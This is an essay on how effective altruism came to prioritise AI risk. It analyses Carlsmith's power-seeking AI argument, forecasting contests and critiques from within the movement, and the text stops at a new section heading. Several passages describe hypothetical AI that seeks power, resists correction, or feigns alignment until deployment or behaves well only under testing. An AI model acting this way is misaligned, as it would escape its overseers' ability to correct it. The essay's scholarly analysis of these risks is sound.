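Credences are supposed to change with the evidence according to Bayes' theorem. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 per cent credence, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that advanced AI systems will commonly deceive their developers. Testers then catch a model deceiving them, and she judges this three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She multiplies the odds by three, which gives 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. A colleague who thinks the result was equally likely either way multiplies by one and stays at 10 per cent. They can use the theorem to see that they disagree about how much the test proves, but not to determine who is right.

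Beckstead's estimate for AGI blended several rough models. One started from a calculation by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, who put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8 per cent before considering more detailed evidence. Beckstead summed up his view on how much computing power AGI would need as "I dunno", and spread his credence from the amount a human brain uses up to a few orders of magnitude less than evolution used. He trusted the final estimate more than the reasoning he offered for it. He more or less admitted that this is guesswork, but a foundation that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on AI is relying on some guess about when AGI will arrive, and other people can try to correct the guess if it is written down.

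Readers can evaluate a conclusion much better if the writer explains where it came from. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Reasoning Transparency*, advised writers to begin with their main conclusions, show which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. Open Philanthropy values this transparency in the analyses it reads and writes, but doesn't try to explain every decision it makes. Its *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* calls near-complete openness appropriate for GiveWell, which exists to advise the public, but not for Open Philanthropy.

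### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) applies these methods to the main argument for worrying about AI. The report was part of the "Worldview Investigations" project at Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked. His EA Forum post sharing it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), describes the views as his own and as rough and unstable.

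Carlsmith worries about AI systems that seek power. A system that makes plans can pursue almost any goal better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. If its goal conflicts with what people want, it has a reason to gain power over them and resist correction. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

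| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
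| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first probability came from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy research. His main doubt about the second was that collections of specialised programs might do most jobs without any of them planning. On the third, he expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, because developers train systems by rewarding their behaviour and don't directly control or understand their goals. But a system needs to behave well only in the situations it meets, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems. A system might pretend to be aligned until its developers released it, though he wasn't sure how common that would be.

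Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give people warning before the fourth premise came true, and companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He still gave it 65 per cent because some developers would be less careful than others and could put pressure on the rest. He thought the fifth premise was less likely, because permanently disempowering everyone is far worse than $1 trillion of damage, which is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He had not thought much about the sixth.

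### Changing the numbers

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, multiplying the premises' probabilities would have given 9.9 per cent with the others unchanged. He had therefore probably become more pessimistic about at least one of the others, unless the increase came from his allowance for dangers outside the argument.

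The third and fifth premises matter a lot because he was so unsure of them. Changing only these two gives the following totals:

| | Premise 5 at 20% | Premise 5 at 40% | Premise 5 at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise 3 at 20%** | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| **Premise 3 at 40%** | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| **Premise 3 at 80%** | 5.1% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

Two people can therefore agree on four premises and still have estimates that differ by a factor of sixteen. They can also both estimate 5 per cent when one expects alignment to be easy but recovery from failure to be hard, and the other expects the reverse. They would probably want to fund different work.

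Other researchers reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment, with funding from Open Philanthropy, also collected estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions. The table below includes the superforecasters' estimates and those of four reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress; Ben Garfinkel, who has scrutinised the classic arguments for AI risk; and the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad.

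| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

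Thorstad's overall estimate is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, although he thinks it more likely that people will be able to build these systems by 2070. Most of the gap comes from the third premise, where his probability is 400 times lower, and the fifth, where it is 80 times lower. Debating AI timelines would therefore not bring them closer to agreement. The method is most useful for locating disagreements this precisely, which it can do even if nobody trusts the overall estimates.

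The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, but much more confident that people would limit the damage. He adjusted his estimate only somewhat towards theirs. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he didn't know how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. Each reason is sensible, but together they mean that outside forecasters could change his estimate substantially only by giving arguments he found convincing.

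### What multiplication can hide

Carlsmith discusses several weaknesses of the method. One is that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat linked premises as independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and that each of three things has an 80 per cent chance of going wrong in a careless world and a 10 per cent chance in a careful one. Each has a 45 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the three chances together gives about 9 per cent. But if the first thing goes wrong, the world is probably careless, so the second becomes 72 per cent likely to go wrong, and if it does, the third becomes 79 per cent likely. The correct chance of all three going wrong is about 26 per cent.

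The number of steps also matters. Someone who is reluctant to give any claim more than 90 per cent can't put an argument with six premises above 53 per cent, or one with twelve above 28 per cent. Rationalists call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Kokotajlo was concerned about it, which may be why he gave a total of 65 per cent when his own figures multiply to 44 per cent. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He didn't consider this much of a check, since he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also said that an argument with few steps can make it easy to miss how many things have to happen. A forecaster commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly said that in geopolitics people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that breaking a forecast into steps usually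 lowers the estimate.

A catastrophe could also happen in ways the premises don't cover. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. The product is therefore a lower bound, and Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two. In the comments, he doubted that such routes made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. His total also leaves out people using AI to seize power.

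Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, objected in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps towards catastrophe, which may push estimates down. He suggested that one could instead ask what has to happen for humanity to reach safety. Suppose safety requires a reliable alignment method, its adoption by every leading developer, and lasting protection against anyone who ignores it. If each has a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before, the chance of reaching safety is only 34 per cent. Listing the conditions for an outcome can make it look unlikely, whether that outcome is disaster or safety. Carlsmith's appendix also states his argument in positive terms, but it keeps the same premises, so it doesn't answer Lifland's objection.

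The figure of 5.1 per cent looks more precise than it is. Carlsmith wrote in the comments that plausible low and high figures for the premises gave totals between about 0.1 and 40 per cent, and that his own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He gave numbers because he thought "significant risk" would be even less clear. He was also concerned that most of the people he discussed AI with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. Carlsmith's report doesn't examine what anyone could do to reduce the risk or how that work compares with other causes, so a funder would need to answer both questions before using it to justify a grant.

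Nonetheless, the report became a standard reference. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its own claims onto Carlsmith's premises. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad cites the report as one of the main defences of the view he criticises.

### Forums and karma

Within two days of Carlsmith posting his draft, Rob Bensinger published a long objection on the EA Forum. He argued that a 5 per cent risk means a 95 per cent chance that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which he thought was far too confident. Carlsmith took the point seriously, but replied that it was weak without evidence about AI itself, since being 95 per cent confident that many other things won't destroy humanity would sound just as strange.

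Readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong vote posts and comments up or down. The resulting score, called karma, affects how prominently each one appears, and users with more karma have stronger votes. On comments, readers can vote separately on whether they agree, so they can upvote a good argument for a conclusion they reject. LessWrong also holds reviews of old posts. In the first, users wrote reviews and voted to choose the best of the more than 2,000 posts published in 2018. This lets users reassess an argument after the original excitement has passed, though they are largely the same readers as before.

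The discussion of Carlsmith's draft shows these habits at their best. Bensinger recalled criticising 80,000 Hours in 2017 for putting the risk of a severe AI catastrophe at 1 to 10 per cent. He believed then that over 80 per cent of specialists put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Another commenter doubted this and offered to bet. They organised a survey instead, and respondents were somewhat less pessimistic than Bensinger had expected. According to a later comment, AI safety researchers put the risk at around 30 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for a group that included Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours and Karnofsky in 2016.

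The commenter thought both figures were open to bias, because a low estimate protects the reputation of whoever makes it, and people who choose to work on AI safety tend to be worried already. Someone else explained why the second effect is hard to correct for. If everyone's estimate contains random error, the people whose errors make them too worried will join the field, and others should discount their views. But if some people are better at noticing an approaching danger, they will also join early, and their worry is a reason for others to take the danger seriously. We can't tell from a survey of the field which explanation is right.

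Karma measures what existing readers value, and they do sometimes reward criticism. Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" has 91 points in *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, a list of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for technical work. But Carlsmith thanks Grace for her comments on his report, so the score is weak evidence of how readers would treat a critic they didn't know.

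### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Beckstead published his credences in 2022 because the Future Fund was offering money to anyone who could change them. He thought outsiders had not scrutinised them enough, and that it was "really possible" that the fund's work on AI was a misguided sideshow. Large changes in either direction would earn a prize:

| Belief | Beckstead's credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
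|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference or a standard critique on any of these questions, and smaller awards starting at $15,000. The staff didn't promise to read everything. They expected a winning entry to attract a lot of positive attention, or be recommended by people they trusted, before they engaged with it seriously. This saved time, but it meant a stranger had to persuade other people before reaching the judges. As a partial safeguard, a panel of superforecasters would review some of the popular or nominated entries and could recommend awards that the fund had missed.

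The contest also tested only part of the case for funding AI. One commenter noted that an entrant who accepted all of Beckstead's probabilities but argued that another cause deserved the money would probably win nothing. The commenter also thought it would be easier to change the fund's priorities by changing its view of how much money alignment needed, which wasn't one of the contest's questions.

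FTX went bankrupt before the December deadline, and Beckstead warned that the fund would very probably never pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor the next year. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for six essays on when AGI would arrive or how likely a loss of control would be. The test was how much an essay informed a panel of Open Philanthropy's staff, who could learn from it without changing their estimates. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and named the winners:

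- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. If investors expected to be either very rich or dead, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates should be higher.
- Quintin Pope won $50,000 for arguing that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI's abilities that would make existing alignment methods fail.
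- David Wheaton won $37,500 for an essay that put the chance of AI systems hiding bad goals during training, by default, below 1 per cent.
- Zach Freitas-Groff won $37,500 for estimating the chance of an AI takeover from broader classes of comparable events.
- Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe from an existential point of view.
- Alex Bates won $25,000 for an analysis of uncertainty in the numbers that go into AI risk forecasts.

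Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament on existential risks, and called the tournament the best recent challenge to its views on AI. This was separate from the $6.3 million in grants it had already recommended for the institute's research after the tournament.

Readers asked whether any of this had changed the judges' minds. Jason Schukraft, who announced the results for Open Philanthropy, replied that the winning entries had not collectively moved their views "a ton". He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, since the contest was meant to find good challenges. His reply included no revised probabilities. One commenter, who had already published a rebuttal to the essay on interest rates, complained that nobody could tell which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. The contest shows that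 Open Philanthropy was willing to pay its critics, but gives outsiders little idea of what it learned from them.

The two funders were also not fully independent of each other. Beckstead said that he relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports and found Carlsmith's probabilities reasonable, though perhaps too low overall. But Beckstead had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, and Carlsmith thanked him in the report's acknowledgements for guidance and support throughout the investigation, so Beckstead's agreement was not an independent check on the report.

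### Why not wait for experts?

Defenders of these methods often point to academia's early neglect of AI risk, which Karnofsky had at first mistaken for informed disagreement. A foundation that waited for a consensus would have missed several years of helping to build the field. Open Philanthropy says it sometimes bets against conventional wisdom and some expert opinion, with little clear evidence, because it expects a few very large successes to make up for many failures. Under this approach, a grant can be reasonable even when the belief behind it is probably false, so it does not show that the foundation is confident in that belief.

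Bensinger thought that people mislead the public when they all play down high estimates to avoid sounding alarmist. He believed this had happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when experts minimised their worries. Beckstead had heard the opposite complaint, that experts could easily refute speculation about AI but didn't bother to. He hoped a large enough prize would show whether this was true, but the fund collapsed before anyone could find out.

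Peer review can also take longer than a new generation of AI models takes to appear. One forum user, who has about ten publications related to AI, praised academics for supporting their claims with careful references. But he thought they favoured conventional topics and precise answers, even when a rough answer to a more important question would be more useful. He gave both academia and the EA Forum an A minus. People can use both, and he noted that many of the most published researchers on global catastrophic risk have some connection with effective altruism.

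No AI system has ever taken power from humanity, so case studies are of limited use and people have to rely on analogies. Some argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so people should be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith found this suggestive but far from conclusive, partly because chimpanzees could not influence how humans evolved, while people can shape the AI systems they build. He accepted that forecasts about the distant future are famously unreliable, but thought people could still do better than "brute agnosticism".

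Experiments can't settle the matter either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) explains that nobody can ethically test a system until it fails if the failure might destroy civilisation, and that an advanced system might behave well only while people are testing it. But Navaie, an engineer at Lancaster University, concludes that this calls for stricter standards of evidence, including independent checks. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found that nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The result is only suggestive, because the sample was small, he classified the papers alone, and they came from alignment research in general. Independent checking is also a weak point of Carlsmith's report. He was unusually open about his doubts, but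 nobody can check a probability for 2070 against the outcome for decades, and many of the people who commented on his drafts were already part of the field.

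## Criticism from inside the movement

Some of the most detailed criticism of how effective altruism came to put AI first has come from people who share its aims, several of whom work on AI risk. Most accept that AI could be dangerous. They complain that members believed the arguments too easily, and that the way the movement hires, funds and recruits makes its mistakes hard to correct.

### The gaps Garfinkel found

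In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) told a London conference of effective altruists that the published arguments for putting AI first were not decisive. He worked on AI governance at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Only about 5 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grants then went to AI risk, but people were already changing careers to work on it. He wanted effective altruists to check the reasoning before the commitment grew.

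Garfinkel disagreed with the many members who found it obvious that a technology likely to transform the world must be a good thing to work on. He argued that electricity and the steam engine also transformed the world, yet an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could have done very little with a foreseeable effect today. A longtermist needs leverage, meaning an outcome that is not yet settled but will last once it is.

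He considered three ways in which AI might let people influence the distant future. First, AI might make war between great powers more likely, but hardly anyone had studied this, and even a fairly large war might not affect the distant future. Second, decisions about AI might become permanent, but he could think of few human choices, apart from the major religions, that had lasted even for centuries. Third, an AI system might cause a catastrophic accident. The argument for this risk rested mainly on *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and most of it predated the rise of deep learning.

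In most of the accident stories, one system suddenly became far more capable than everything else, and then somebody gave it a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Machine learning developers tend instead to give a system feedback from the start, while it gradually becomes more capable. The stories also assumed that human preferences were too subtle for a machine to learn, but machines had already learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks that nobody can specify precisely either.

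Garfinkel still thought AI safety and governance were better bets than most other work. He saw no cause that offered a sure way to improve the far future, and he guessed that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI with its very long-term effects in mind.

Readers of Garfinkel's transcript disputed the comparison with steam. One pointed out that an AI accident might kill everyone, which was never true of steam engines. Another wrote that a triangular wheel was never going to succeed, but many kinds of AI system might become powerful, so people could influence which kind came first.

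Effective altruists have since done more than anyone else to supply the missing written arguments. For instance, none of the premises in Carlsmith's report requires a single system to leap ahead of all the others. Garfinkel reviewed the report and wasn't persuaded, but it let him show exactly where he disagreed.

Written criticism has also become easier to find. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* said that "We have no good critics", because machine learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth a long reply. Thorstad and the winners of Open Philanthropy's essay contest have since written long replies, though few of these critics are leading AI researchers.

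Later developments have supported Garfinkel's doubt about human preferences. A commenter returned to the thread four years later to describe Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", in which a chatbot rewrites its own answer to be more ethical and then learns to answer more like the rewrite. AI systems can evidently work with vague instructions. However, a system may understand what people want without pursuing it, and Carlsmith's argument is about what systems pursue.

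The question of leverage is still the least settled, because Tarsney's answer to it depends on numbers that nobody has.

### Deference and changing reasons

Garfinkel asked his audience to watch for "justification drift". If members stayed just as interested in AI while their reasons kept changing, they might be looking for reasons to support a conclusion they already liked. He had noticed some of this drift in himself, having moved from worrying mainly about accidents to worrying more about instability. He also knew researchers who no longer expected one system to make a sudden leap but still feared an existential accident.

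People can have good reasons for keeping a conclusion when an argument for it fails. One test is whether they became less confident in the meantime, and by 2020 Garfinkel thought longtermists had. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he recalled that around 2017 many of them had thought AGI would probably come soon and suddenly. Some had wondered whether to encourage anyone to start a doctorate in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they graduated. He thought views had since become more moderate and varied.

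This didn't fully reassure him, and he wrote that "something went wrong, epistemically". Many of the arguments that had changed people's minds could have appeared a decade earlier, and some had. He thought members had put too little effort into criticising the classic arguments and deferred too much to one another. He was unsure whether this had led to bad decisions, because so few people worked on AI risk in 2017 that more money and talent may have been justified anyway.

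Another researcher in the thread remembered those years differently. They did not recall anyone seriously suggesting that there was no time for a doctorate, and said that staff at key organisations were already talking in summer 2017 about having moved on from Bostrom's picture. The researcher thought that few individuals had changed their minds and that newcomers had brought the new opinions with them. If so, the apparent fall in confidence is much weaker evidence that members were responding to arguments.

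The two agreed about deference. The researcher described people analysing at length a few cryptic words they had heard third-hand from a presumed authority. At one point, people around the researcher worried that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", without knowing which people or how short. The researcher thought that taking an online course in machine learning would usually have been more productive. These are the memories of two insiders, so they can't show how common such deference was.

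A commenter on a related discussion suggested that members could explain why a respected person believes something instead of just saying that the person believes it, which would give others a reason they can dispute.

### Hiring people who agree

Deference is only one way a group can end up thinking alike. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had been around the movement since 2015, warned in 2020 about its preference for "value-aligned" people, meaning those who share its goals and ways of thinking. She found the term, which is unrelated to AI alignment, in documents from several central organisations but could find no agreed definition.

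Organisations have a good reason to want people who already agree on the basics, since a team of them can get more done. Cremer objected that nobody knows the best way to improve the world, so effective altruists need colleagues who will notice when they are wrong. In her experience, the movement welcomed small disagreements but took large ones as a sign that someone didn't belong. Members also revered intelligence, so critics risked looking as though they had failed to understand.

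Even a mild preference for people who agree can have a large effect when it is applied repeatedly. Suppose 60 per cent of a large pool of equally able people think AI should come first, and recruiters are twice as likely to choose someone who agrees. Of the people they hire, 75 per cent will agree. If leaders then promote from that group with the same preference, 86 per cent of the senior staff will agree, and after another round 92 per cent will. A newcomer could easily think that many people had reached the same conclusion independently, when the majority grew through selection without anyone being persuaded.

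Cremer based her claim that members think alike partly on surveys. In 2019, 81 per cent of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, compared with 23 per cent of professional philosophers in a separate survey. Three per cent favoured deontology, which puts duties first, compared with 25 per cent of the philosophers. But a movement devoted to producing the best results will attract consequentialists even if it excludes nobody. Cremer acknowledged that she had little data on how people in the movement thought, and asked the movement to collect more.

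One reply was that almost every ethical theory favours preventing human extinction. On this view, effective altruists who work on existential risk are more like an interest group for future generations than a world government, so they don't need to represent everyone. This is a better defence of their goals than of their forecasts, because people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still make the same mistake about whether AI is likely to cause it.

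### "Democratising Risk"

Cremer then criticised the research behind the movement's priorities. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that the methods for studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer wrote that effective altruists funded, populated and drove the field.

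Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines longtermism, transhumanism (the hope of improving human beings through technology) and total utilitarianism (which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live). On this approach, an existential catastrophe is the loss of an enormously valuable future. Surviving for millions of years without industry would count as a catastrophe, though people who care more about freedom or equality might be content with it. Cremer and Kemp objected that most people don't share these values, although researchers in the field often speak on behalf of humanity.

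Cremer and Kemp thought such assumptions also limited which policies researchers took seriously. Many in the field favour developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp found little peer-reviewed evidence for this strategy and asked why it should be more feasible than banning a dangerous technology. They recommended involving people with a wider range of values, learning from how other fields assess complex risks, and making policy more democratically.

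The paper became better known for what happened before it came out. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that more than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and that the published text was version 28. She said many reviewers were helpful and fair, but that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. She also said some senior scholars had tried to stop them publishing it, for fear that offending Open Philanthropy and other funders would cost them grants. Cremer said she didn't know whether the fear was justified.

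Funders replied in the thread. MacAskill said he was sorry about what the paper's authors had been through and offered to help pay for critical work. A grantmaker said the paper wouldn't count against them or their institutions, and another commenter wrote that whoever had warned them about funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, also said it wanted to fund critiques.

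Some readers thought the paper had met resistance because it was weak. A commenter called Rubi complained that it covered too much, asserted more than it argued, and ignored the obvious difficulty of giving future generations a vote. Rubi also asked what "tried to prevent" publication meant, and whether anyone had really threatened to withdraw money. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to identify open questions, not settle them, and that no other paper in the field had to rebut every possible objection. Another commenter argued that present-day democracy is undemocratic towards people not yet born, who may greatly outnumber us.

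The funders' assurances probably removed some of the fear, but funders can sincerely welcome criticism and still think work they disagree with is badly argued. Several commenters noticed this problem, but none had a good solution. More funders would help, since one person's judgement would matter less. Cremer and Kemp published the paper as a book chapter in 2024 despite the resistance, but nobody can tell how many similar papers people decided not to write.

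### What research on groups shows

In January 2023, two months after FTX went bankrupt, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published "Doing EA Better", a critique of more than 20,000 words. They said research on collective intelligence suggests that groups solve problems better when they are diverse, fairly equal and open to outside information, but that effective altruism was uniform, hierarchical and insular. Their imagined typical member, Sam, was a young white man from a well-off family with a degree from an elite university.

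Part of the case for diversity is arithmetic. For any set of numerical guesses,

(group's error)² = average of (each member's error)² − average of (each member's distance from the group's average)²

where the group's error is how far the average guess is from the truth. Suppose three people guess how many years away AGI is, and the true answer is 30:

| Guesses | Average guess | Group's error |
|---|---|---|
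| 10, 12 and 14 | 12 | 18 years |
| 10, 20 and 45 | 25 | 5 years |
| 10, 12 and 158 | 60 | 30 years |

The second group does better because its members' mistakes partly cancel out. The third is even more diverse but does worse than the first, because one member is so far off. Adding people who think differently helps only if they also know something and don't all make the same mistake.

Experiments support the critics up to a point. Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in 2010 that small groups did better on a range of tasks when their members were good at reading one another's feelings and took turns speaking, and that this mattered more than the members' intelligence. Later researchers have disputed how much individual intelligence matters. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that when people saw one another's estimates, the estimates became more alike and people became more confident,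 but not more accurate, which resembles what Garfinkel feared about deference.

But these tasks were short and had answers that the experimenters could check, so they were very unlike forecasting AI over decades in a community of thousands. The experiments also don't show which kinds of diversity would help. A sceptical machine learning researcher from Sam's university might correct more of his mistakes about AI than a longtermist from a different country would. Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, argue that how well groups work together affects the outcome of many, if not all, risks. Sandberg worked at Bostrom's institute, so people at the centre of the field had already taken up the subject, though that is much easier than reorganising a movement around it.

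"Doing EA Better" had firmer evidence about money. A few closely connected funders paid for most work on existential risk, and Coefficient Giving still supplies most of the movement's money for it. The paper's contributors stayed anonymous because they feared losing grants. A commenter who doubted that this fear was justified asked for examples of critics who had suffered serious consequences. The contributors replied that there were few examples because frightened people don't publish. That may be true, but they would give the same answer if almost nobody was frightened. A confidential survey of grantees and rejected applicants could provide better evidence.

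### Recruiting students

Students often meet effective altruism before they know much about AI, so they have particular reason to defer to others. In 2022 and 2023 several people complained on the EA Forum about how university groups recruited. Organisers wanted committed members, and it is easier to count students who have changed their plans than to judge how carefully they thought about it. This makes a student who accepts the case for prioritising AI after a few meetings look like a success and one who wants to spend a year on the objections look like a failure, so the group may lose the people most likely to find its mistakes.

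According to one long-standing member, the movement had always to some degree judged its recruitment programmes mainly by how many people moved into AI careers, which gave organisers an incentive to steer students towards them. A rising number of young people choosing AI safety is therefore poor evidence that the case for it is persuasive, though this doesn't show that organisers hid objections or that their students reasoned badly.

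Some groups have since changed their names and now present themselves as AI safety or "AI security" groups. This is more honest towards students who would otherwise come to discuss charity and leave with advice about AI. But those students may never hear AI compared with any other cause.

### Dropping the name

The same member made a broader complaint in 2025, that people who had come to AI through effective altruism were calling themselves simply AI safety workers and that many had stopped asking what would do the most good. To illustrate this, the member described a retreat for about 25 people, held by a renamed local group. The member said the retreat was partly fictional, so the account is not evidence for the complaint. Only three or four people there were vegetarian or vegan, though the member would once have expected about 70 per cent. When someone gave a talk about earning to give,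 a few listeners seemed offended.

The writer accepted that the name "effective altruism" puts some people off, and that organisations need allies who have never heard of it. But the writer warned that organisations might play down their real goals to gain influence and then forget them, as politicians do. A commenter described three ways this could happen. An organisation might keep gathering influence and never use it. It might hire people with other priorities, who gradually change what it does. Or its staff might want the respect of people in government and business, who care little about existential risk.

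The writer had also met people who had finished a popular AI safety course without learning that anyone worried about existential risk. The course's introductory reading covered discrimination, copyright and privacy first. This is almost the opposite of the complaint about student groups, which was that recruiters had once pushed newcomers towards a conclusion.

Defenders of 80,000 Hours' focus on AI call it more honest than appearing undecided. One critic replied that this assumes AI is the best cause. Some people may do more good working for animals than they ever could in AI, and an adviser who has stopped comparing causes won't notice. The argument is strong when applied to advisers and funders, whose job is to choose among causes. It is weaker when applied to people already working on one, since neither someone employed to test AI models nor a malaria nurse needs to reconsider their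 choice of cause every month.

In October 2025, MacAskill proposed that effective altruists take on neglected questions that AGI would raise alongside alignment, as a middle course between returning to their older causes and merging into the AI safety field. The questions include whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, what character developers should give them, and how to stop a few people from using them to seize power. Under his proposal, the movement would again have problems to prioritise among, though most of them matter only if AGI is coming.

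### Paying for criticism

Effective altruists often answer the charge of insularity by pointing out how much criticism they invite. In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest that offered about $100,000 for critiques of the movement. One of the top prizes went to a review of a model that Open Philanthropy had used to forecast AI. Another entry, written under a pseudonym to protect the writer's career, won no prize. It warned about conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed a few months later.

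The blogger Scott Alexander argued that year that effective altruists were too fond of vague criticism. In his view, they happily listened to people who said the movement was too arrogant or ignored political systems, because such criticism didn't require them to do anything in particular. He thought specific criticism was more useful but much less welcome. For example, he observed that psychiatrists would applaud a lecture on their profession's failings but bristle if someone attacked a treatment they prescribed.

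"Doing EA Better" said almost the reverse, that the movement accepted small technical corrections and resisted criticism of its foundations. The entry about Bankman-Fried fits both accounts, since it was specific and also questioned where the movement got its money. How general a criticism is may matter less than who would have to act on it. Turning down a major donor would have cost a great deal of money, far more than a funder loses by correcting a forecast.

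Cremer called on the movement to break up its large funding bodies, let members help decide who gets grants, protect whistleblowers, open up its leaders' meetings and pay for critical work. Funders did start paying for more criticism. After FTX collapsed, *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows?* said there had been surprisingly little public discussion of adopting her proposals. One obstacle is that most of the large funders are private foundations. A commenter asked Cremer which "we" could break them up, and another member later argued that the community doesn't own its donors' money.

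### Whether criticism changed any decision about AI

A commenter on Garfinkel's 2020 post proposed judging the movement by its grants and career changes, because nobody can do much about its average member's opinions. By that measure, criticism from inside has had little visible effect. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus in 2025, and Coefficient Giving greatly increased its AI grants in 2026. Each gave the prospect of powerful AI as its main reason, and none said any of the critics described here had changed its course.

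One of Cremer's proposals was to involve more people in funding decisions, but Coefficient Giving's faster grantmaking now involves fewer people.

Critics have changed the movement's arguments more than its budgets. Fewer people now base the case for AI safety on a single system suddenly leaping ahead, and Garfinkel thought a 2018 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had done much to change members' minds. Views on banning or delaying technology have changed too. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that the field dismissed such measures as impossible, but 80,000 Hours was urging people by 2026 to press AI companies to slow down. Rapid progress in AI is a more likely cause of this change than their paper.

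Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute is the oldest of these criticisms and the clearest case of one affecting funding. It mattered so much partly because GiveWell's donors trusted him, and he went on to control far more money himself. Garfinkel, Cremer and the student organisers did not control any grants.

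## Criticism from sociology and AI ethics

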